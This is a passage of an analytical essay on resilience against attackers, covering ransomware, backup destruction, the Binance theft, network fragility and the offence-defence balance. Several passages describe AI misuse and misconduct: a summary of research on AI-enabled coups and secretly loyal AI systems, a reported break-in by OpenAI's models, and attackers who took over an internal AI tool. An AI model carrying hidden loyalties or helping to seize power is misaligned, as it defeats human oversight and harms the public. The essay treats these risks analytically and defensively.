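**Spare capacity** works well against moderate surges. If the health service in the earlier example could treat 120 patients a day instead of 100, the backlog would peak at 900 instead of 1,500, and the service would clear it in about 23 days instead of 75. But in normal times, with 80 patients a day, a third of its capacity would be idle. The extra capacity would hardly matter in an extreme surge of 1,000 new patients a day for a month, when it would reduce the backlog only from 27,000 to 26,400.

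A service can avoid paying idle staff all year by relying on surge capacity, the extra staff, supplies and equipment it brings in when demand jumps. But the extra help is often less effective. *COVID‐19 Mortality in Swedish Intensive Care Units* cites research linking higher death rates to more patients per nurse and to the use of staff who did not usually work in intensive care.

**Triage** means treating the most important cases first. It suits software flaws because attackers will exploit only about 14 of every 1,000 typical flaws. A team that can fix only 100 of the 1,000 in time would catch one or two of those 14 by choosing at random, but might catch 12 with a good way of choosing.

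Choosing well is difficult. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends looking beyond severity scores to evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the affected system and the harm to the business. A US government directive uses similar criteria for federal agencies. But evidence of exploitation appears only after an attack has begun, and Aspen Digital cites an average of less than a day between a flaw's publication and its first use. The 1.4% could also rise if AI made attacks easier to carry out. If nearly every case is serious, as in a deadly pandemic, responders doing triage are mostly deciding who goes without treatment.

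Using several suppliers makes it less likely that everything fails together. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. If everyone uses the same supplier, everyone fails together once a century on average. With four independent suppliers that each serve a quarter of users, one quarter will fail about once every 25 years, but the other three quarters can usually help. The drawbacks are more frequent failures, more products for staff to learn and more code to maintain. The suppliers may also be less independent than they look, for example if all four use the same open-source library. An easier safeguard is to send each update to a small share of computers first, as CrowdStrike began to do after its failure.

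AI can increase responders' capacity, even on a large scale. By November 2026, Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 flaws that year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), and Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix them. But Microsoft has thousands of engineers and controls its own code, while open-source maintainers lack its staff and budget. Speeding up one step of their work mostly moves the backlog to the next. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges this, describing the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find.

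Verifying flaws before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick runs a much smaller search, verifies each flaw, and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. If AI systems learned to verify flaws reliably, maintainers could handle many more reports. The same systems would also help attackers, so the backlog would shrink only if repairs sped up more than attacks did.

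Defenders also need to know that their AI system will be available in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for help with the analysis, according to Aspen Digital. Hugging Face's staff had to run the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

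## Opponents who attack the means of recovery

Many recovery plans are based on experience with storms, fires and broken machines, which don't deliberately target what people need for repairs. A human attacker can study the plan and destroy those things first. For example, an attacker who brings down power lines might also attack the repair crews. A plan that has worked in dozens of accidents can therefore fail the first time someone deliberately attacks it.

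### Random losses and chosen targets

A network is a set of nodes joined by links, such as airports joined by air routes. In some networks all nodes have roughly the same number of links, while in others most have only one or two and a few hubs have a great many. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared how the two kinds cope with losing nodes. They built computer models with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each, then removed nodes either at random, as accidents would, or starting with the best connected, as an informed attacker would.

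In the network with hubs, randomly removing 5% of nodes did not change the average distance between the rest, because nearly all the removed nodes had few connections. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled that distance, and removing the best-connected 18% or so broke the network into small fragments. The network without hubs broke up when about 28% of its nodes were removed, with little difference between random and targeted removal.

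Real networks behaved like the model with hubs. Albert and colleagues used a map of 6,209 of the networks that make up the Internet. Removing 2.5% of them at random did not change the distance between those that remained, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing about 3% this way, fewer than 200 networks, broke the mapped Internet into pieces. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, describes a similar pattern in food webs, which survive the random loss of most species but collapse once the best-connected fifth are gone.

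These results probably exaggerate how fragile the physical Internet is. In 2005 John Doyle, David Alderson and colleagues objected that its best-connected routers mostly sit near the edges, where each serves many customers. Losing one cuts off those customers but leaves the core working. Albert and colleagues also didn't allow for repair of the nodes they removed. But they were right that when a few parts of a system support the rest, a good record against accidents is weak evidence that the system will withstand attacks.

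Spare copies can give false confidence for a similar reason. Suppose a company keeps three copies of its data, and each has a 5% chance of failing when the company needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000. But if a single administrator's password can delete all three, and an attacker has a 20% chance of stealing it, the company has at least a 20% chance of losing everything in an attack.

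### Planning against someone who can see the plan

Military planners use defender-attacker-defender models to decide what to protect. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, assume that an intelligent attacker can see the defences before choosing a target. One of their examples is the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil store. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, apply a defender-attacker-defender model to a transport network.

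1. The defender invests, for example by strengthening a site or buying spare equipment.
2. The attacker sees the investment and picks the attack that will do the most damage.
3. The defender recovers as well as possible with whatever is left.

If *x* is the investment, *y* the attack, *z* the recovery and *L* the resulting loss, the defender wants to find

min over *x* of [ max over *y* of ( min over *z* of *L*(*x*, *y*, *z*) ) ]

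Planners solve this backwards. They first work out the best recovery for every combination of investment and attack, then find the worst attack against each investment, and finally choose the investment whose worst attack does the least harm.

Suppose a water company has two pumping stations. North supplies 60,000 homes and South supplies 50,000. The company can afford to make one station indestructible, or to buy mobile pumps that can supply 30,000 homes from either site. One storm in ten destroys North, three in ten destroy South, and no storm destroys both. An attacker can destroy one station. The table gives the number of homes left without water.

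| Investment | Average storm | Attacker who can't see it and hits the larger station | Attacker who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect South | 6,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Protect North | 15,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Mobile pumps | 9,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The company should protect South if the threat is storms, which hit it most often, and North if the threat is an attacker who always targets the larger station. If the attacker can see the investment, however, protecting North only diverts the attack to South, and the mobile pumps become the best choice. They work equally well whether or not the attacker knows about them, because the company waits until after the attack to decide where to send them.

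Secrecy would also help. If the company secretly chose North with a probability of six in eleven and South otherwise, an attacker would cut off about 27,000 homes on average, whichever station it hit. That is slightly better than the pumps, but a spy who revealed the choice would raise the loss to 50,000 or 60,000 homes.

The pumps are a means of recovery, so they are a target too. If the attacker bribes someone to disable them before destroying North, 60,000 homes lose their water, and the company would have done better to protect North.

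Real problems are much larger. An attacker who can hit five of 100 sites has about 75 million combinations to choose from, so planners need special algorithms. The model also assumes an all-knowing attacker, which is deliberately pessimistic, and the hackers who struggled with the PHP flaws fell well short of that. But the model is too optimistic in ending after one round. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes attackers and defenders who use AI and keep adapting to each other.

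### Ransomware and backups

Ransomware criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. A victim with good backups can restore the files and refuse to pay, so the criminals have a reason to destroy the backups first. Kutscher (2026) calls this "recovery denial" in *M-Trends 2026*, which summarizes more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025, ransomware groups targeted backups, the systems that control who can log in, and the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. An attacker who controls that software can disable all the virtual computers at once. According to Google Cloud, attackers targeted this software in about 43% of the ransomware intrusions its staff handled in 2025, up from 29% the year before.

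Defenders also have less time to protect their backups. One group often breaks in and hands its access to another, which carries out the attack. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The most detailed figures on backups come from an early-2024 survey of 2,974 victims for the security company Sophos. Adam reports in *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* that attackers tried to reach the backups in 94% of cases and that 57% of those attempts succeeded. Victims who lost their backups had median recovery costs of $3 million, compared with $375,000 for the others, and were almost twice as likely to pay the ransom. Some of this gap probably exists because organisations with poorly protected backups have weak defences in general.

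More recent surveys report opposite trends in recovery. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), which covers 2,158 victims, attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases, and 66% of those victims restored data from backups, up from 54% a year earlier. But in a survey of 700 IT decision-makers described in StorageNewsletter's *Object First-Sponsored Omdia Research* (2026), only 39% of victims had recovered at least three-quarters of their data, down from 57% in 2024. Both could be true, since a victim can use a backup and still lose a lot of data. Object First, which sponsored the second survey, sells backup storage that nobody can alter, so it benefits from poor recovery results.

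In the Sophos survey, only 2% of victims with encrypted data got none of it back. But 48% paid the ransom, so some recoveries depended on the criminals' cooperation. An attacker who wants to cause damage has no reason to supply a working key, unlike criminals who want to keep collecting ransoms.

In June 2024, during an outbreak of mpox, attackers deleted data from systems at South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service, including a backup server. The attack also affected the public hospitals that rely on the service for tests. Laboratories could still test samples, but staff had to phone doctors with urgent results. A more capable attacker could time such an attack to coincide with a deliberate epidemic.

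### Ukraine's grid and Maersk's directory

The hackers who cut electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 also tried to delay the repair. They flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report blackouts, and cut the backup power at control centres, which left some operators without power. They also erased computers and disabled equipment that operators needed to control substations remotely. Engineers still restored electricity within hours because the hackers couldn't reach the manual switches through a network, but the control centres were not fully working more than two months later.

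NotPetya, a malicious program released in June 2017, looked like ransomware, but its victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, it destroyed the directory that recorded who could use which systems. Staff could not restart the network without that directory.

Maersk had about 150 copies of the directory on servers that constantly updated each other. Any server could replace one that failed, which protected well against ordinary breakdowns. NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data to Britain, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London.

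Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. Its chairman said that volumes fell by only 20% in the meantime because staff did so much of the work by hand. There is no sign that the attackers were targeting Maersk in particular, or its directory. An attacker who had studied the company might have waited until the server in Ghana was back online, so that the attack would reach it too.

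### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered software tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. This was a successful recovery by the usual standards, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.

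In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and invited him to interviews at a company that didn't exist. During the interviews he downloaded a test assignment that contained malicious code. On 20 October, according to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), they used his computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it they took over the computers of two more employees, including the engineer from June. Nine days later they used that engineer's new credentials to start emptying Binance's online wallets, taking more than 233 million units of one currency within four minutes.

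An internal AI tool with access to many employees' machines is a hub, because whoever controls it can reach many other parts of the network. Attackers have exploited AI tools elsewhere too. Kutscher describes malware that checks a victim's computer for AI tools and uses them to search for configuration files. He does not think AI directly caused the breaches of 2025, most of which still began with ordinary human and organisational mistakes.

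By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, according to Constantin. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool. Customers could recover fully because Binance could afford to pay them, even though most of the money was still missing. The case also complicates the idea that people become more resilient by learning from failure. Binance repaired the damage in June, but the attackers also learned from that attempt and made better use of what they learned.

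### Courts, elections and trust

Societies also need ways to recover from bad or unlawful decisions. Courts can cancel an illegal order, voters can remove a government, and journalists can tell people what happened. These means of recovery depend on people who are willing to use them, so nobody can restore them from a backup. They also depend on communication. An attacker who can imitate officials convincingly could send false instructions during a blackout, and people who had received a few might ignore the real ones.

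In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament and the election commission. Members of parliament climbed fences to get past the police, and 190 members voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, and voters elected a new president in June. The court noted that parliament could vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

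Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a protection against coups. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace them with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company might also build secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is much better than people at strategy, persuasion and hacking.

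Suppose each participant in a coup has a 0.5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm in time. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody does so is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%. With 20 participants, it is about 90%. These numbers are invented, and real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch what their colleagues do. But involving fewer people still removes many chances to stop the coup.

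AI could also make a coup harder to reverse. After an ordinary coup, the new rulers still need people to run the ministries, police the streets and pay taxes, so strikes and mass refusal can bring them down. Rulers with an obedient AI workforce would depend on the population much less. They could use the same systems to watch for organised opposition, replace judges and control the counting of votes. Courts and elections might still exist but lose the power to check or remove the rulers.

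Competition in AI may not prevent a coup, though some object that no group is likely to have such systems to itself. Rival companies and foreign governments are building AI too, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. But a coup can be over in days, and a public model is little use against armed drones that someone else controls.

Another objection is that armies will still need people for a long time, and will test AI systems before trusting them with weapons. This would make an early AI-enabled coup much less likely. The objection is weaker over the longer term, because rival armies have a reason to automate, and because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. Tests would also have to find loyalties deliberately hidden in the systems.

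AI could even make coups harder if developers trained it to refuse illegal orders, since such a system can't be bribed or frightened. Davidson and colleagues recommend this training, along with audits for secret loyalties and several independent suppliers for critical government systems. They also want developers to share their strongest systems with several parties, such as different branches of government. Sharing them conflicts somewhat with nonproliferation, because limiting access to a dangerous model makes it harder for terrorists to get but increases the power of the people who have it.

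Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. The claim that one could become permanent is based on reasoning about AI systems that armies do not yet have, and many dictatorships that once looked secure have fallen. If the claim is right, most of the protection has to be in place before the coup, because the people who would normally organise the recovery would be among its first targets.

### Recovery that is harder to attack

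**Offline copies** protect data because a hacker can't reach a disk on a shelf. Maersk had such a copy by luck, but organisations can plan to keep one. Kutscher recommends separating backups from the company's main login system and storing them where nobody can change or delete them. In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that ministries could store their data abroad. According to Microsoft, an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre.

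A backup can preserve an intruder's changes along with the owner's data. Kutscher reports that cyber espionage goes undiscovered for a median of 122 days. If a company keeps its backups for 90 days, then in at least half of such cases every copy dates from after the break-in. The company may still rescue its documents, but it should reinstall its software from clean originals. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Trends* warns that attackers also tamper with backup settings in ways that a victim might notice only when trying to restore the data. Regular practice restorations can reveal such tampering earlier.

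**Manual fallback** worked in Ukraine and at Maersk, but organisations tend to lose it as they automate. A company that replaces most of its clerks with AI agents may have nobody left to do the work by hand.

Some defences rest on physical limits that an attacker cannot reprogram. A mechanical valve releases pressure regardless of commands from the control computer, and a respirator filters out particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus. A cryptocurrency exchange that keeps only 5% of its funds in online wallets cannot lose more than 5% through those wallets. Attackers can still trick people into bypassing such limits. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by deceiving the staff who approved a transfer out of offline storage.

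### Whether resilience deters attack

If attackers expect people to recover quickly, they may not bother to attack. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) make this argument about biological weapons in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. Governments usually deter attacks by threatening to punish the attacker or by making the attack likely to fail. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think these methods are insufficient against biological attacks, because identifying the attacker may take a long time. A country that detects an outbreak early, treats people quickly and keeps its economy running gives the attacker less to gain, even if nobody ever identifies the attacker.

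Suppose an attack costs the attacker 20 units and has a 50% chance of gaining 100. The expected profit is 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. If better recovery reduces the gain to 30, the expected profit falls to −5, and a calculating attacker will give up.

Ransomware offers a partial test of whether the ability to recover deters attackers. Sophos found that the median ransom demand fell from $2 million in its 2024 survey to $698,000 in 2026. The share of victims who restored their data from backups fell from 68% to 66% over the same period, so wider use of backups can't explain the lower demands. Criminals may have moved to smaller victims. The share of attacks that ended with encrypted data rose from 50% to 56% in the past year, so the prospect that most victims will restore their files has not deterred criminals.

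Deterrence works only if the attacker knows about the defences, and that knowledge can help the attacker plan. The water company could safely advertise its mobile pumps, because they worked equally well against an attacker who knew about them, but not which station it had left unprotected. A government that wants to deter attacks should therefore publicise general capacities, such as fast vaccine production or large stocks of respirators, and keep quiet about particular weaknesses.

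The argument is weakest for attackers who do not weigh costs and gains in this way. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say older forms of deterrence fall short partly because of nonstate groups and risk-tolerant states, but their own proposal faces the same problem. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, believed a world-ending war was coming. A group like that may attack even if it expects most people to survive. An AI system outside human control might be equally hard to deter.

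Against such attackers, recovery can still save lives, but other measures have to make the attack less likely. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept this in practice, since their strategy includes preventive measures such as compulsory screening of DNA orders and safety tests for advanced AI models.

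## When attack costs far less than defence

A defence that works every time can still fail as a policy if it costs too much. The offence-defence balance expresses the two sides' costs as a ratio. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for wars over territory as the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence.

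Suppose sabotaging an electrical substation costs $20,000 and protecting it costs $1 million, 50 times as much. A government might accept that ratio because it is far richer than a small group of saboteurs. But if the saboteurs can choose among 1,000 substations, the government has to protect all of them, at a cost of $1 billion, or 50,000 times the cost of the attack.

With most crimes, a society doesn't try to stop every attempt. It is cheaper to let some thefts happen, for example, and compensate the victims. A society can't take this approach if a single successful attack would be a catastrophe.

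### Many people with a small chance each

The number of possible attackers matters as well as the ratio of attack costs to defence costs. If 1,000 people each independently have a 0.1% chance per year of trying to cause a catastrophe and succeeding, the chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 63% a year.

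The table shows how this yearly chance depends on the number of people and on whether a defence stops most attempts that would otherwise succeed.

| Defence | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Stops 90% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Stops 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Stopping 90% of attempts would be a great achievement for most security services. Here it reduces the yearly chance of a successful attack from 63% to 9.5%, which still compounds to 63% over ten years. If the capability spreads from 1,000 people to 10,000 in the meantime, the yearly chance returns to 63%.

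These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently. If one attack inspires others, attempts will cluster, so more years will be quiet and some will be much worse.

### An invention with no affordable defence

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

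Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, countries cannot reliably cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By his definition, devastation is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade, which would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

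Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard might have kept quiet, but other scientists would have found the same method. Governments might have banned glass, but pieces would have remained scattered across the landscape, and the threat of punishment would not have deterred everyone.

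In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic one, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make more of them. Recovery would then bring the danger back, because survivors who relearned how to make glass and generate electricity could make bombs again.

A technology that is harder to use can still be a black ball if it does more damage. Most cities would probably survive if a team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But if the same effort could produce a biological weapon that killed billions, one successful team would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

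Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from technologies that make such destruction possible by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. One person might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range that spans a factor of about 8,000. Halving the number of attackers would make the difference between devastation and survival only in a narrow part of that range, about 8% of it if each factor of ten is equally likely.

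Bostrom concludes that general protection would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In one of his scenarios, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which AI systems monitor. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world economic output. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, and says almost nothing about the dangers of such surveillance because he considers them well known.

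In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend and pointed out that heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, since stronger government has extreme risks too.

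The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is already vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence about future inventions, because one discovery can break a trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the US armed forces, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. The protection that Sandberg describes could also weaken if AI systems did the support team's work.

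Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but argues that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire engines, building codes and fire-resistant materials. Whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. So building defences in advance could make some inventions less dangerous, if people knew which defences they would need.

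Nielsen contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. Nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies. He is very reluctant to accept mass surveillance, given the history of secret police forces such as the Stasi. He would rather find a system that strongly guarantees both the protection of liberty and the prevention of catastrophes, but he does not yet know how to design one.

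### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million may be more or less than is needed to overcome $2 million. A wall along half of a border, for example, does little good because an army can go round it. Doubling the length closes the gap, so the second half of the money buys far more protection than the first.

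They find a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which an attacker finds *A* and a defender finds *D*, each searching at random. The expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

*S* = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker has nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But that number falls back to nine if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

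Garfinkel and Dafoe explain this with two effects. At low levels of spending, attackers exploit gaps in the defence, and more spending helps them find more gaps. At high levels, defenders have closed nearly all the gaps.

They expect the pattern wherever four conditions hold. First, a full defence at any one point stops attacks there. Second, defenders can eventually cover every point. Third, at some lower level of defensive spending, the attacker can find a poorly defended point. Fourth, the attack does real harm if it succeeds at even one point, but fails overall if defenders stop it at every point.

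Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If it fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. An attack with 100 missiles would produce four hits on average, and one with 1,000 would produce 40, even though the defender also fired ten times as many interceptors. Such a defence gets worse as both sides fire more, particularly if one hit is enough to sink the ship.

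The result for software is more hopeful, but it depends on a flaw becoming harmless once the defender finds it. Maintainers had repaired at most 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. If attackers find *A* of *N* flaws, and defenders find *D* but repair only a share *f* of those, attackers can still use *A* × (1 − *f* × *D*/*N*). At 12%, if both sides find all 100 flaws, the attacker can still use 88 of them. If both sides increase their effort equally, the number of flaws the attacker can use eventually falls only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. Defenders also have to repair flaws faster than developers add new ones.

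The model is too pessimistic because it treats the attacker's and defender's searches for flaws as unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender. The defender benefits only if the repair reaches users before the attack does.

Biology may not follow the same pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a weaker model helped design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers, though this depends on the price of particular defences.

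### Whether the balance has changed much before

History gives some reason to doubt forecasts that the advantage will suddenly shift to attackers. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers still have not overwhelmed the internet. War deaths per capita varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies replaced horses and swords with tanks and aircraft. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

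A possible explanation is that most attackers also have something to defend. An invader has to hold the land it captures, and a criminal hacker has to protect his own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore creates problems for attackers too.

People also adapt by switching to something else. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of oil rising from $100 to $200 a barrel. A plastics manufacturer may be able to replace each barrel with $150 of vegetable oil, so its costs don't double. Similarly, a politician threatened by more accurate rifles can speak indoors rather than find a way to stop bullets in the open air.

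*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* agrees that this question is central to whether people could defend themselves against an AI system with hostile goals. But war deaths are a poor measure of the balance, because they also depend on politics, alliances and the size of armies. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break their walls, and machine guns and barbed wire later helped defenders again. Such changes can matter a lot without producing a long-run trend in deaths. The explanation that attackers have something to defend also doesn't apply to a terrorist who expects to die.

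Pessimists add that defence has to hold against every cheap weapon that could cause a catastrophe, so doing well on average is not enough. If there are ten such weapons and defenders have an independent 95% chance of withstanding each one, their chance of withstanding all ten is about 60%. An attacker could also concentrate on the weapon that defenders are least able to withstand.

This argument is sound if one success is enough, but it is easy to overstate because many attacks have to succeed at several stages. A hacker who breaks into a power company still has to reach the control equipment and keep engineers from restoring power.

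### Different balances for different conflicts

A 2026 essay argues that the ratio of attack costs to defence costs depends on who attacks whom and for what, so there is no single offence-defence balance. For example, capturing half of a mountainous country might cost three times as much as defending that half, but if the population is too small to guard the whole territory, capturing all of it might cost no more than defending it.

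Rivals can also attack each other, so each conflict has two ratios. Suppose it costs country A three times as much to attack country B as it costs B to defend itself, a ratio of 3:1. B can attack A for a sixth of what A would need for its defence, a ratio of 1:6. The essay multiplies them to get a compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The result is below 1, so the conflict as a whole favours attack. A needs three units to attack but six to defend itself, if B spends one unit in either case. A may therefore prefer to strike first, even though it must outspend B to do so. If A builds fortifications that improve the second ratio to 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1, and both countries have more reason to stay on the defensive.

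The same fortifications that protect A against invasion could make another conflict more dangerous. In the essay's example, a third country has a biological weapon but has never used it against A, because the disease might spread back across the border. A's new walls remove that fear, which makes a pandemic more likely. If the compound balance between these two countries falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the balances in the two conflicts is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4.

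This is a useful warning, but the arithmetic is rough. It assumes B would spend the same on attack as on defence, and the essay leaves open how to combine several conflicts. An average is also a poor guide to catastrophes, because a safer border doesn't make up for a disease that could kill most of the population. The compound balance also doesn't apply to a lone terrorist, who has no territory for a state to attack.

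*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can also refer to the amount of damage or the difficulty of an attack. It suggests that deciding which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, since the goal either way is to help defenders more.

### Evidence from software

Defenders have an advantage in software because they can change their own code. According to *AI and the Offense / Defence Balance in Software Security* (2026), Mozilla reported that Claude Mythos had found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and Mozilla released the fixes in a single new version. An earlier scan with an older Anthropic model had led to 22 security fixes. Firefox's code is public, so attackers could search it too, but only Mozilla could send repairs to all its users. Companies that keep their code private have a further advantage because attackers can't read it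 without stealing it.

Defenders can also slow attackers down. A network might require a second login before anyone can reach the payment system, which gives staff more time to notice an intruder. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks such delays could help defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, but says this is far from guaranteed. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also describes a possible long-term shift towards defence if investment and coordination continue. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that attackers gain first and defenders later, but it doesn't show how long the first stage will last.

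CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describes the traditional problem that defenders must protect a vast number of entry points, while attackers need to succeed only once. It adds that the rising cost of running the most capable AI models may make this worse. An attacker can spend heavily on one promising target, but a defender may have to pay to check every system it owns.

Many defenders also won't get the best tools, or won't have staff who can use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that a balance that favours defence helps only companies that invest in it. A forum post called *The dual use gap* lists small organisations, local governments and open-source maintainers among those who might miss out. An attacker can try the same method on thousands of them, while each defence has to work with a different mix of old software and equipment.

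Attackers and defenders often use the same tools. Any program that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, unless access to it is restricted. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026) notes that open models like GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its own break-in, are available to anyone.

AI may therefore improve the balance for Mozilla while worsening it for a small hospital. If attackers mainly want money, the overall effect could still be tolerable, because banks and large software companies can protect themselves. It would be much more worrying if a poorly defended organisation controlled something whose failure could cause a catastrophe.

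### Removing an option or watching for its use

When detection becomes too expensive, defenders can sometimes make the dangerous action impossible. A bank that uses AI agents to make payments could monitor them for suspicious transfers or give them no way to make large, irreversible transfers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares these approaches mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee work for the US Federal Reserve system but present the paper as preliminary and the views as their own.

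In their model, attackers become more capable at a constant rate *g*, and detection has to keep pace. If detection initially costs *k* per year, its total cost over an endless future is

*C* = *k* / (*r* − *g*)

The discount rate, *r*, makes later costs count for less. With their illustrative values of *k* = 0.5 and *r* = 10%, detection costs 5 units if attackers don't improve, 10 if they improve by 5% a year, and 50 if they improve by 9% a year. Removing the dangerous option has a one-off cost of 2 units, however capable attackers become. A defender with a budget of 8 units can afford detection only if attackers improve by no more than 3.75% a year.

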